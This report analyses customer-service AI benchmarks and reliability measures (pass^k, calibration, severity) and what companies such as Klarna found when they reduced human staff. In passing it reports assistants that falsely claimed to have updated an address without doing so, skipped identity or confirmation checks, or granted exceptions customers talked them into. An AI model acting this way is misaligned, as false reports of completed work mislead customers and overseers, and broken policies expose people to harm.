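Each task has a customer, a written policy, a database, and a set of functions that read or change the database. Yao and colleagues wrote 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. Another language model, GPT-4, plays the customer and improvises its messages from a brief that the assistant can't see. The assistant sees the policy and the list of functions, but it can read the database only by calling functions.

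One task brief describes a customer named Mei Davis, postcode 80217, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". She can either return her water bottle or exchange her pet bed and office chair, and she wants to know how much each request would save.

In one possible successful attempt, the assistant finds her account from her name and postcode and opens the order. It looks up cheaper versions of the bed and the chair, and sees in the policy that it can make only one return or exchange. It tells her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She chooses the return, and the assistant calls the return function with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.

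When the conversation ends, software calculates a reward:

r = r_action × r_output

r_action is 1 if the database exactly matches the expected final state, and 0 otherwise. r_output is 1 if the assistant's messages contain the information the customer needed, in this case "54.04" and "41.64". The attempt succeeds only if both are 1. If an assistant tries a task n times and succeeds c times, it scores c/n on that task, and the average over all tasks is its success rate (pass^1). Completing the same task correctly every time is harder, and Yao and colleagues measure it separately.

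Nobody has to judge the conversation, and the assistant can word its replies in any way. But the marking is sometimes too lenient. An assistant that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm breaks the shop's policy, yet it passes because the database ends up in the right state. The marking can also be harsh by a company's standards. The assistant can transfer the customer to a person, but doing so here leaves the order unchanged, so the attempt fails. Returning the wrong item would fail in the same way, although most companies would much prefer the transfer.

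### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2 per cent of shop tasks and 35.2 per cent of airline tasks. The older GPT-3.5 succeeded on 20.0 per cent and 10.8 per cent.

Yao and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's failed shop conversations. Four failures came from mistakes in the customer's brief, which the researchers corrected. Of the other 36, 55 per cent involved wrong details, such as picking the wrong lamp from a long list or miscalculating a total. In 25 per cent, the assistant took the wrong kind of action because it misunderstood or ignored a rule. In 19 per cent, it dealt with only part of the request, for instance by checking one order when the customer wanted the address corrected on all of them.

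Without the written policy, GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks fell by only 4.4 percentage points, which suggests that it had mostly relied on common sense. On airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell by 22.4 points.

A successor, τ²-bench (2025), added a telecom company whose customers have trouble with their phone service, mobile data or picture messages. The customer can use functions too, so the assistant may have to talk them through fixing their own phone. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that success depends on the final state, such as whether the phone's data connection works.

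In the table below, GPT-4o's scores are from 2024. The scores for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), and the score for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's own announcement of the model, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). All the scores are for written conversations.

| Tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop | 61.2% | 76% | 81% | – |
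| Airline | 35.2% | 53% | 83% | – |
| Telecom | – | 34% | 90% | 98.0% |

The failure rate on airline tasks fell from about 65 per cent to 17, and GPT-5.5's score on telecom tasks is equivalent to failing two or three out of 114. The biggest improvement is between GPT-4.1, which replies straight away, and GPT-5, which first works through the problem in text that the customer doesn't see.

The columns aren't strictly comparable, since the later version of the shop has 114 tasks and different models have played the customer. OpenAI published the 98.0 per cent figure for its own model at a product launch, although it states that it did no prompt tuning (adjusting the model's instructions to suit the test).

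Sierra has also published the tasks, so they may be in newer models' training data, which would raise the models' scores without making them better at serving customers. This is unlikely to explain GPT-5's score of 90 per cent, because OpenAI released GPT-5 only about two months after the telecom tasks came out. The second premise looks sound for written tasks where the rules are readily available.

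By 2026, the best models were failing so few telecom tasks that their scores barely differed. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the telecom test with a harder one from Sierra in its overall index of model ability.

### Rules that the assistant has to find

In the shop and airline tests, the assistant is given the whole policy at the start of every conversation, but a real bank's rules would fill hundreds of pages. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced τ-Banking, a test set in an imaginary financial company with 698 documents. Some describe fees and interest rates, and others give staff procedures, such as how to replace a stolen card. The assistant starts with 14 functions and can use another 51 only after finding them in the documents.

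On average, a task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 function calls. In one task, a customer who has lost their wallet asks to freeze a bank card. Given the card's rules and recent transactions, the assistant has to cancel it instead.

GPT-5.2 had the best success rate on the 97 tasks, 25.52 per cent, when it searched the documents with typed commands. Without any documents, the models averaged about 2 per cent, which is about what they would score by passing only the two tasks that test whether an assistant makes things up when information is missing.

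To find out how much of the difficulty lay in searching, Shi and colleagues gave each model exactly the documents that the task required. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 24.74 to 39.69 per cent, the best result, and GPT-5.2's rose from 25.52 to 32.73 per cent. Having the right documents therefore removed about a fifth of Claude's failures and a tenth of GPT-5.2's. When models were given all 698 documents at once, the best score was about 12 per cent, worse than when they searched.

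Most failures thus occurred even when the model had the right pages. Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failures and then grouped the explanations, so the shares they report are rough:

- Poor searching and unwarranted assumptions accounted for about 23 per cent. When a customer wanted to know which account had the highest referral bonus, many assistants assumed that the customer meant credit cards.
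- Products whose terms affect one another accounted for about 14.5 per cent. One credit card raises the interest on a savings account, but a different savings account pays more without the card. Many assistants recommended the card anyway.
- In about 5 per cent, the assistant did things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, but many assistants dealt with the two requests in whatever order the customer had mentioned them.
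- In about 4 per cent, the assistant took the customer's word for something it could have checked. One customer claimed that the bank had approved all their disputes, although the system had just shown one still under review.

### Whether the banking score has doubled

By 1 December 2026, the best score was about twice as high. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses a newer name for the same test, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3 per cent, Grok 4.6 at 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5. The order of these three means very little, because each model attempts the 97 tasks five times and the gap between first and third is about four conversations out of 485.

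Artificial Analysis's set-up differs slightly from the original. It uses a later version (1.0.1) of the data and marking software, and GPT-5.4 Mini plays the customer instead of GPT-5.2. Its assistants can search for keywords and text patterns but can't run commands of their choosing. The search method probably matters little, because GPT-5.2 scored 24.48 per cent with keyword search in the original study, about one percentage point below its best. The new version and the change of simulated customer could matter more.

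*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on version 1.0.1, using keyword search and with GPT-5.2 as the customer. Sonnet 5 is newer than the Claude models in the original study, but with its reasoning effort set to medium, it succeeded only 24.8 per cent of the time. So the new version didn't by itself lift scores far above 25 per cent, and most of the rise to 51 per cent probably reflects better models. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because GPT-5.4 Mini may be an easier or harder customer than GPT-5.2.

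### Where the remaining errors arise

GPT-5.5 failed 2 per cent of telecom tasks, while GPT-5.2 failed about 75 per cent of banking tasks. Most of that gap must come from the difference in tasks, because GPT-5.5 came out about four months after GPT-5.2, and the top banking score was still only 51 per cent that December.

Models have become very good at following a procedure when they know which one applies. They still often fail to work out which rules apply, how those rules interact, and whether what the customer says is true. These errors are hard for a supervisor to notice. For example, a recommendation for the second-best savings account looks reasonable in a transcript, and a representative would have to know the bank's products well to see the mistake.

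These errors also come from the model, at least when it has the right documents. For each task, two reviewers who had not written it confirmed that its documents were sufficient and worked through at least one valid solution. Their reviews show that people can solve the tasks, but don't measure how often a busy representative would.

A company might still prevent some of these errors by telling the assistant more. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes a memory system for AI assistants, let Claude Sonnet 5 save a written rule after each failure, based on the correct sequence of actions. Its average success rate across four attempts at each task rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. This isn't comparable with an ordinary score, because the model had in effect seen the answers before retrying the tasks. Most attempts still failed, although the average includes first attempts, before the model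 had received any correction on that task.

The banking scores don't predict how often a real bank's assistant would fail. Shi and colleagues steer many conversations towards awkward cases, whereas real customers also ask about balances and opening hours, so the scores are lower than a company should expect from its normal mix of questions. However, the imaginary bank's documents are consistent and up to date. The benchmark therefore leaves out the errors a real assistant would make because a document gave last year's return deadline or a page was missing. The balance between these two effects will differ from company to company.

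### Spoken service

AI assistants are likely to be much less accurate on the phone than their scores in text conversations suggest. Ray and colleagues tested voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 tasks from the shop, the airline and the telecom company. These models process speech directly and can listen while they talk. Another model played the customer, using a synthetic voice.

In one version of the test, the callers had American accents and called from quiet places. In a more realistic version, the callers had a range of accents, and the calls included background noise, gaps in the audio, coughs and interruptions.

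| Conversation | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken, clear sound | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| Spoken, realistic sound | 26% | 35% | 38% |

GPT-5 scored 85 per cent on the same tasks in writing. Part of its advantage over voice models is that it can reason for as long as it needs before it writes, while a caller expects an answer within a second or so. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, scored 54 per cent in writing, hardly better than the best voice model with clear sound.

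Many calls went wrong at the start because the assistants misheard names and email addresses, even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and so couldn't find the account. Reasoning mistakes were more common than transcription mistakes, though, among tasks that models could do in writing but most voice assistants failed when the audio was clear. In one call, the assistant claimed to have updated a shipping address without calling any function.

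The assistants also spoke at the wrong times. OpenAI's assistant ignored only 6 per cent of sounds that needed no reply, such as a cough, an "mm-hmm" or a remark to someone else in the room. xAI's assistant interrupted the caller in 84 per cent of turns.

Accents affected some companies' models much more than others. When Ray and colleagues changed only the accents in the shop tasks, xAI's success rate fell from 48 to 30 per cent and OpenAI's from 71 to 60, while Google's fell by one percentage point. They treat these results as tentative because the voices were synthetic. If the results hold for real callers, a company could see an acceptable average success rate while its assistant fails most customers with a particular accent. The models date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones may do better.

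### Errors in the tasks

Errors in the tests cause some of the failures. Later audits found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. If a task's expected final state is wrong, an assistant that handles the task correctly is marked as failing, and its score comes out too low.

Faulty tasks could lower scores considerably. If GPT-4o had no chance of passing any of the 24 faulty tasks, its 35.2 per cent would amount to 17.6 successes on the 26 sound tasks, or about 68 per cent. That is an extreme case, but some of the rise in airline scores since 2024 could come from repairs to the tasks rather than from better models. A faulty answer key can also raise scores, by passing an assistant that makes the same mistake as the key.

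The simulated customer can also make an attempt fail, by giving the wrong personal details or contradicting itself. This is rare in τ-Banking. Two annotators familiar with customer service read 194 conversations and found four in which the customer made an error serious enough to stop a correct assistant from succeeding. Errors at that rate would lower the score by at most about two percentage points.

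Customer errors caused failures more often on the phone. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and found that the customer caused 14 of the failures. They had chosen some tasks that models could do in writing but most voice assistants failed with clear sound, and others that most voice assistants could do with clear sound but failed with realistic sound. The customer's share of all failures may therefore differ, but customer errors probably make the published voice scores a little too low.

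### Simulated customers and real ones

A simulated customer can be unrealistic even if it never makes a mistake. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks. The assistant was the same throughout.

The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave all their details at the start, whereas real people give them gradually. They were rarely unsure of what they wanted, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to try another approach instead of complaining. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and report that the assistant had a higher success rate with simulated customers than with real people. This bias therefore inflates success rates, while most task errors lower them.

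To measure the size of the gap, they sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculated

ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

where |S_b| is the number of tasks in band b, N is the total number of tasks, and p_sim(b) and p_human(b) are the assistant's success rates in that band with simulated and human customers. The result (the "expected calibration error") is the average gap between the two rates, whichever is higher. It was 9.6 percentage points when GPT-4o played the customer and 17.2 when GPT-5.1 did. But different groups of people also differed from one another by 8.1 points on this measure. With some simulators, then, the gap is hardly larger than the ordinary variation between groups of people, while with others it is about twice as large.

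The participants were themselves acting from a brief. Someone who has really missed a flight may be angrier or less clear than someone paid to imagine it, so the true gap could be wider. The participants also rated the assistant after each conversation, and their ratings had little to do with whether it had passed. A customer may dislike a correct refusal, or be happy with a conversation that left the wrong entry in the database.

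Since 2024, researchers have used GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini to simulate the customer in different tests. If they had used the same model throughout, the simulated customer's helpfulness would have raised all the scores and left the trend more or less intact. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, a more capable model was not reliably a more realistic customer. Part of a rise in scores between tests with different simulated customers may therefore come from an easier customer.

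## Consistency, warning signs and severity of errors

A success rate is an average, so it does not show whether errors are scattered or share a cause, as they did with the outdated returns page. This difference also affects which conversations a company should send to people. Suppose two airlines each have an assistant that handles 90 per cent of requests correctly. One assistant mishandles every group booking, a tenth of all requests, and gets everything else right. The other can handle any kind of request but makes a mistake in one conversation out of ten, at random.

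The airline with the group booking problem can send every group booking to a representative. Its staff then handle 10 per cent of conversations, and no errors remain. The airline whose assistant makes errors at random can't do this, because a simple date change is as likely to go wrong as a group booking. It has to check every conversation, find some other warning sign, or accept the errors.

### Success on every attempt

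Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k that separates these cases. It is the chance that an assistant completes the same task correctly in all of k attempts, averaged over tasks. For example, if eight customers make the same request in slightly different words, pass^8 for that request is the chance that all eight get the right result.

If p is the chance that the assistant succeeds at a task, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is p^k. Pass^k is the average of p^k across all tasks. The assistant that fails only on group bookings has p = 1 on 90 per cent of tasks and p = 0 on the rest, so its pass^8 is 0.9 × 1^8 + 0.1 × 0^8 = 0.90. The assistant that fails at random has p = 0.9 on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

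Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If an assistant tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. For example, if an assistant succeeds in four out of five attempts, there are ten possible pairs of attempts, and both attempts succeeded in six of them. Its estimated pass^2 on that task is 0.6.

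Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky run of successes raises the result more than an unlucky run lowers it. For example, an assistant with an 80 per cent chance of success on a task has a true pass^4 of 0.41, but this method gives 0.52 on average when the success rate comes from only five attempts.

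The two airlines also need different remedies for errors. Trying again has a 90 per cent chance of fixing a date change that failed at random, but a group booking would fail every time. An airline could also catch random errors by having the assistant work out each request twice before changing anything. If the two attempts are independent, one will be right and the other wrong in 18 per cent of conversations, and a representative could settle those. Both attempts would be wrong in only 1 per cent. A second attempt would do little for group bookings, because the assistant might make the same mistake twice.

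Sending the cases an assistant repeatedly gets wrong to human staff works only if the company can recognise those cases at the start of a conversation. Group bookings, for example, are easy to spot. But an assistant might fail whenever two of a customer's requests affect each other, which may not become clear until the conversation is nearly over.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a consistency test would have exposed problems with New York City's chatbot, because the chatbot gave different answers to the same question. It sometimes did, but it also gave the same wrong answer about housing vouchers ten times in a row, and a consistency test would have given those answers a perfect score.

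### What repeated trials have shown

When Yao and colleagues ran their shop tasks repeatedly in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of attempts on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all of eight attempts, was just under 25 per cent. Its pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent if it had had the same 61 per cent chance on every task, and 61 per cent if it had always passed the same tasks and always failed the others. So it could do some tasks dependably, but its results on many others varied between attempts. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, who worded the request differently each time.

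Models were also inconsistent on the harder banking tasks. Shi and colleagues reported in March 2026 that no model achieved a pass^4 above 13.4 per cent when it had to find the documents itself. GPT-5.2 achieved that top score, and succeeded in 24.7 per cent of single attempts with the same search method.

As a rough reconstruction, these percentages match 96 successes across four attempts at each of the 97 tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 13 tasks all four times, which accounts for 52 successes. The other 44 must have come from 15 to 44 tasks that it passed only some of the time, and it failed the remaining 40 to 69 tasks on every attempt.

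A bank could give the assistant the 13 tasks it handles dependably and send the ones it can't do to representatives. The tasks in between are harder to assign, because a successful test wouldn't mean that the next customer would get the right result.

Giving the models the right documents made them more consistent as well as more accurate. With the documents supplied, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 39.7 per cent of single attempts, and its pass^4 was 26.8 per cent, or 26 tasks. The best success rate on the banking test has roughly doubled since then, so pass^4 has probably risen too.

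### Rewording, confidence and severity

Consistency is only one property that affects how much supervision an assistant needs. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University also measure how well an assistant performs when conditions change, whether it can recognise its own failures, and how much harm its errors do.

Robustness to rewording is how well an assistant maintains its success rate when customers phrase the same request differently. For example, an assistant might book the right flight for a customer who asks for one "departing Friday morning" but choose the wrong day when another writes "leaving on Friday AM". The score is the success rate on reworded requests divided by the success rate on the original ones, capped at 1. An assistant that completes 80 per cent of the original requests and 72 per cent of the reworded ones scores 0.90. Low robustness makes it hard to choose conversations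 for review by topic, because requests on the same topic can succeed or fail depending on their wording.

Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and how often it is right. An assistant that reports 80 per cent confidence on a thousand refund requests is perfectly calibrated on them if it handles 800 correctly, and badly overconfident if it handles only 550. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, with conversations grouped by stated confidence.

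Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate the conversations that went right from those that went wrong. For refunds, it is the chance that one the assistant handled correctly has a higher confidence score than one it got wrong. Perfect separation gives 1, and uninformative scores give 0.5.

Severity is the amount of harm an error does. An assistant that gives the wrong closing time for a shop may waste a customer's afternoon, while one that reads out another customer's address may put someone in danger. Rabanser and colleagues look for broken rules as well as bad outcomes. In one of their examples, an airline's assistant skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. The caller is the passenger, so no harm is done, but a stranger who guessed a reference could get access to a booking in the same way.

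### Why calibration doesn't show which conversations to check

A company can rely on a well-calibrated assistant to flag its own mistakes only if the assistant's confidence also differs between good and bad conversations.

Two assistants could each handle 1,000 conversations and get 100 wrong. One might always report 90 per cent confidence, while the other reports either 98 or 58 per cent.

| Stated confidence | Conversations | Errors | Actual success rate |
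| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 98% | 800 | 16 | 98% |
| 58% | 200 | 84 | 58% |

Both assistants are perfectly calibrated, but when one gives every conversation a score of 90 per cent, the company can't use the scores to choose which conversations to check. If its representatives check 200, they can expect to find 20 errors, the same as if they had picked at random. With the assistant that gives two different scores, they can check the 200 conversations marked 58 per cent and expect to find 84 errors. Selective review depends on this kind of information, which can greatly lower the cost of supervision.

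Poor calibration is easier to work around. Suppose an assistant reports 99 per cent confidence whenever it is right and 95 per cent whenever it is wrong. It is very overconfident about its mistakes, but the company can find the pattern by reviewing a batch of conversations, then send every answer with confidence below 97 per cent to a person.

Researchers often combine the two properties in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. The assistant that always reports 90 per cent then scores 0.91. The one with two confidence levels scores only slightly higher, about 0.94, although it would help representatives find four times as many errors.

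### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The customer service part of the study used only the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. The other part used 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding a fact on the web or reading a spreadsheet.

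The researchers ran each model on every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, they set the model to always choose the most likely next word, which removes one source of variation. They point out that companies may use other settings, so a deployed assistant could be less consistent than it was in the tests.

They then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request, with typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. The simulated customer kept up the same style throughout the conversation.
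- The testing software made function calls fail at random, for instance by timing out or returning an error. It triggered a fault in 20 per cent of calls.
- The airline's software presented the same information in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00", or with new names for the data fields.

The test of technical faults was milder than its 20 per cent initial failure rate suggests. In the published outline of the code, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery, so the assistant would encounter a lasting failure in only about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

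After each conversation, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the full record for broken rules, including unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and exceptions the customer had talked the assistant into.

### Results on the airline tasks

Over the two years, the models' overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has lagged well behind accuracy. The separate measures of reliability are more useful than the overall one for deciding how to supervise an assistant, because they changed in different ways.

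Consistency remained modest, and even recent models often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models behave more variably because they can approach a task in more ways. On the airline tasks, models that reason before they reply were no more consistent than those that don't.

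Most of the leading models handled reworded airline requests well. Rewording reduced performance more on the general tasks, probably because the airline's software allows only a few kinds of action. A model that slightly misunderstands a request to change a flight may still call the right function, but one that slightly misreads a research question can end up searching for the wrong thing. A company whose assistant answers open-ended questions should therefore be cautious about relying on the airline result.

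The results for confidence are harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues write that both calibration and discrimination have generally improved on the airline tasks, but their detailed plots show severe overconfidence in every model, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models. For most models, picking conversations to check by low confidence was no better than picking at random, though it worked somewhat better for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Discrimination has thus improved from a very low level, and a company would be unwise to rely on most of these models' confidence to decide which conversations to check.

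Other warning signs might work better. The researchers asked models to rate themselves because outside users of a commercial model usually can't see its internal calculations. They also describe training separate software on past conversations that people have marked as right or wrong, but consider this impractical for typical users. It may be more practical for a large company with years of reviewed transcripts, and Verint already sold software in 2020 that flagged conversations likely to contain a misunderstanding.

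In the study, the models gave their confidence scores after the conversation had ended, too late for a warning to stop a refund. The study did not test whether scores given before the assistant acts are better or worse.

The clearest improvement was in rule-following. The best recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation for every model was a wrong amount of money, such as an excessive refund or an incorrect charge. This suggests that supervision would be useful for refunds and charges, where a person or a simple calculation in the company's payment software could check every amount before the money moves.

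The severity scores should be interpreted with caution. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings into weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. GPT-4o was instructed to rate the exposure of personal information between 6 and 8, which converts to a weight of 0.5. One leaked address therefore counts the same as two minor mistakes, though few companies would consider them equally serious. GPT-4o is also older than most of the models it evaluated and may have missed some violations.

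Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as 1 minus the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. An assistant that breaks a minor rule in 4 per cent of conversations scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), the same as one that does something disastrous in 1 per cent. A company should therefore look at how often each kind of violation occurs, not just at the combined score. They left safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages elsewhere couldn't hide rare disasters.

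### How much reliability has lagged behind accuracy

The overall score is an uncertain measure of the lag because Rabanser and colleagues calculate it by averaging three scores, for consistency, robustness and confidence.

Two ninths of the overall score measure how well the assistant copes with technical faults and changes of format. Most models scored close to the maximum on these, so they had little room to improve. Another two ninths measure whether the assistant takes the same steps and uses the same amount of computing each time. These matter for audits and budgets, but a customer who gets the correct refund won't care whether the assistant looked up the order before or after the address. Slow progress on these parts would hold down the overall score even if customers were getting much more dependable service.

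The confidence part has the opposite problem, because it can rise even when the warning signs don't improve. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence scores 0.76. If its success rate rises to 90 per cent and it always reports 90 per cent confidence, it scores 0.91, though its confidence is still the same for good and bad conversations.

The conclusion is therefore strongest for individual results. Models became more accurate, but the same request could still succeed for one customer and fail for another. Most models gave little useful warning of which would happen.

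### Whether high accuracy makes these measures redundant

An assistant that never failed would not need separate measures of reliability, because it would be consistent, could safely report complete confidence, and would make no severe errors. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that current models are far from perfect, and that researchers will keep writing harder tests as models improve. Until models are perfect, two equally accurate ones may fail in very different ways.

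This reply is only partly convincing, because consistency starts to matter less well before a model becomes perfect. For any success rate, pass^8 is lowest when failures are spread evenly over all tasks and highest when they always fall on the same ones. The range between the two shrinks quickly as accuracy rises:

| Success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
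| 61.2% (GPT-4o, shop tasks) | 2% | 61.2% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 98% (GPT-5.5, telecom tasks) | 85% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

The success rate gives a very good idea of how dependable the assistant is when it is 99.9 per cent, but almost none when it is 61 per cent. A company also has to care about its own customers' requests rather than the hardest test researchers can devise. The objection already has some force if those requests resemble the telecom tasks, but very little if they resemble the banking tasks, where the best models still fail about half the time.

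High accuracy does much less to show whether an assistant's errors are consistent, come with warning signs or cause serious harm. An assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a month with a 98 per cent success rate still gets 2,000 wrong. Unless those errors involve the same type of request or come with low confidence scores, the company has to check almost every conversation or accept the errors. They would be a nuisance if the assistant gave customers the wrong closing time, but could be ruinous if it sent refunds to the wrong people.

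So the objection is reasonable for consistency at very high success rates, but not for discrimination or severity, which affect the choice of supervision as long as the assistant makes errors.

### How much a small set of tasks can show

The airline results come from 26 tasks and five attempts, or 130 conversations per model. It is tempting to treat these as 130 separate pieces of evidence, but five attempts at one task say a lot about that task and nothing about the others. Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, show how to allow for this. If there are M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

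B/M + W/(M × N)

B is how much the assistant's true chance of success varies between tasks, and W is how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. More attempts at each task shrink only the second term, so a tester needs more tasks to shrink the first.

In one worked example, a simulated assistant tries each of 20 tasks 20 times and succeeds 48 per cent of the time. Treating all 400 results as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the average) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, almost three times as large.

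For a model in the Princeton study that succeeds on 80 per cent of the airline tasks, the same formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points if its failures are completely random and 7.8 if it always fails the same tasks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all of them tried the same tasks, but small differences in reliability could easily disappear with a different set of 26 tasks. The discrimination results are especially fragile because a model with an 80 per cent success rate would fail only about 26 conversations, perhaps all on the same five or six tasks.

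More tasks would help only if they resembled what real customers ask. Milletarì and Kundu's formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the requests an assistant will face, but τ-bench uses tasks deliberately written to test complicated rules. The Princeton researchers also used only one set-up for connecting the models to the airline's software, and another might give different results.

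The study also can't show how newer models behave, since it includes none of the three models that led the banking test in December 2026. Newer models may well have improved on consistency or discrimination, but the two years of results are a reason not to assume so, because earlier gains in accuracy did not reliably bring such improvements.

### Whether rankings by pass^k are stable

Rankings by pass^k are even easier to misread than rankings by success rate, because a task counts fully only if the assistant never fails it. The best pass^4 on the banking tasks in March 2026 amounted to 13 tasks out of 97. That score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so an assistant that passed only nine tasks every time might do just as well on a different set of banking tasks.

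Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact margin of error for pass^k on a single task, and cite an anonymous 2026 manuscript titled *Are agent reliability rankings real?*. Their method can be used to check a ranking, but they don't test a published one. They note that on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, no model was consistently best across all types of business, even if it led on average, so an insurance company can't assume that the overall leader is the best choice for insurance tasks.

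A company can also use their formulas when deciding which requests to leave unsupervised. If an assistant passes a test five times out of five, the simplest calculation gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that success is certain. An assistant with only a 55 per cent chance of success would pass all five about one time in twenty. To be 95 per cent sure that the true success rate on a type of request is above 99 per cent, the company would need about 300 successes without a failure.

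It may also have to repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of an Alibaba model, one with further training, on 507 Thinkingbox tasks from five types of business. The further training raised the average success rate in all five, for example from 48 to 62 per cent in banking support. But the success rate fell on 126 of the tasks, while it rose on 291 and stayed the same on 90.

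Some of those falls were probably due to chance, as only 164 of the 417 changes, up or down, were clearly larger than chance would explain. But a company that had stopped supervising the requests its old model handled well could find that the better model gets some of them wrong.

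## What companies found when they reduced human involvement

Several large firms have reduced human involvement in their customer service. Their experience tests the second premise more directly than a benchmark can, because the customers and their problems were real. It is also much less controlled, because the companies chose which figures to publish and other things, such as the number of customers, were changing at the same time.

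A company can employ fewer representatives, transfer fewer conversations to them, or check the assistant's answers less, and news reports often treat these separate decisions as one. A company that lays off people who only answered questions about passwords may supervise the assistant as closely as before. If it hides the link to a representative, nobody loses their job, but customers lose a way to get errors corrected. If it stops reading transcripts, errors will take longer to find, even though staffing and transfers may not change.

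### How containment can rise while resolution falls

Companies like to announce how many conversations their assistant "handles", which usually means something close to the containment rate.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 customer conversations a month. In the same month, it installs a better model and moves the link for contacting a representative to a page that few customers find. The resolution rate here is the share of all conversations in which the assistant or a representative solved the customer's problem.

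| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved by the assistant | 500 | 550 |
| Transferred and solved | 360 | 180 |
| Transferred but not solved | 40 | 20 |
| Not transferred and not solved | 100 | 250 |
| Containment rate | 60% | 80% |
| Resolution rate | 86% | 73% |

The new model solves 50 more problems than the old one, and the shop can truthfully announce that its assistant now handles 80 per cent of conversations. But 130 more customers a month leave with their problem unsolved. If 100 of them try the assistant again and it fails again, the containment rate rises to 82 per cent.

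Salesforce, which sells business software including a tool for building assistants, said in early 2025 that the assistant on its own help site had handled about 380,000 requests, resolving 84 per cent and passing only 2 per cent to a person. That leaves 14 per cent, or about 53,000 requests, that the assistant neither resolved nor passed on, which readers could not have known from the 2 per cent figure alone. Some of those customers may have found the answer elsewhere on the site.

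### Klarna's first figures

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, made the best-known attempt to hand customer service to software. In February 2024 it announced results from its AI assistant's first month. OpenAI, which supplied the model, lists these results in a customer profile of Klarna. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time representatives. Customers were as satisfied with it as with people, made 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

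The 700 workers were never Klarna's employees, although Fortune (2024) inferred that this apparent success had changed how Klarna hired. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024), chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained that Klarna bought its customer service from outside suppliers and now needed an average of a little over 2,000 of their representatives instead of 3,000. The $40 million that Klarna expected to gain in 2024 was the difference between its budget for these suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. Klarna had laid off about 800 of its own staff in 2022, but for unrelated reasons, and none of them worked in customer service.

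By these figures, the assistant's share of the chats was much larger than its share of the work. It took two-thirds of the chats but did the work of 700 representatives, less than a quarter of the 3,000. Presumably the chats it took were the short ones, and representatives also had phone calls to answer.

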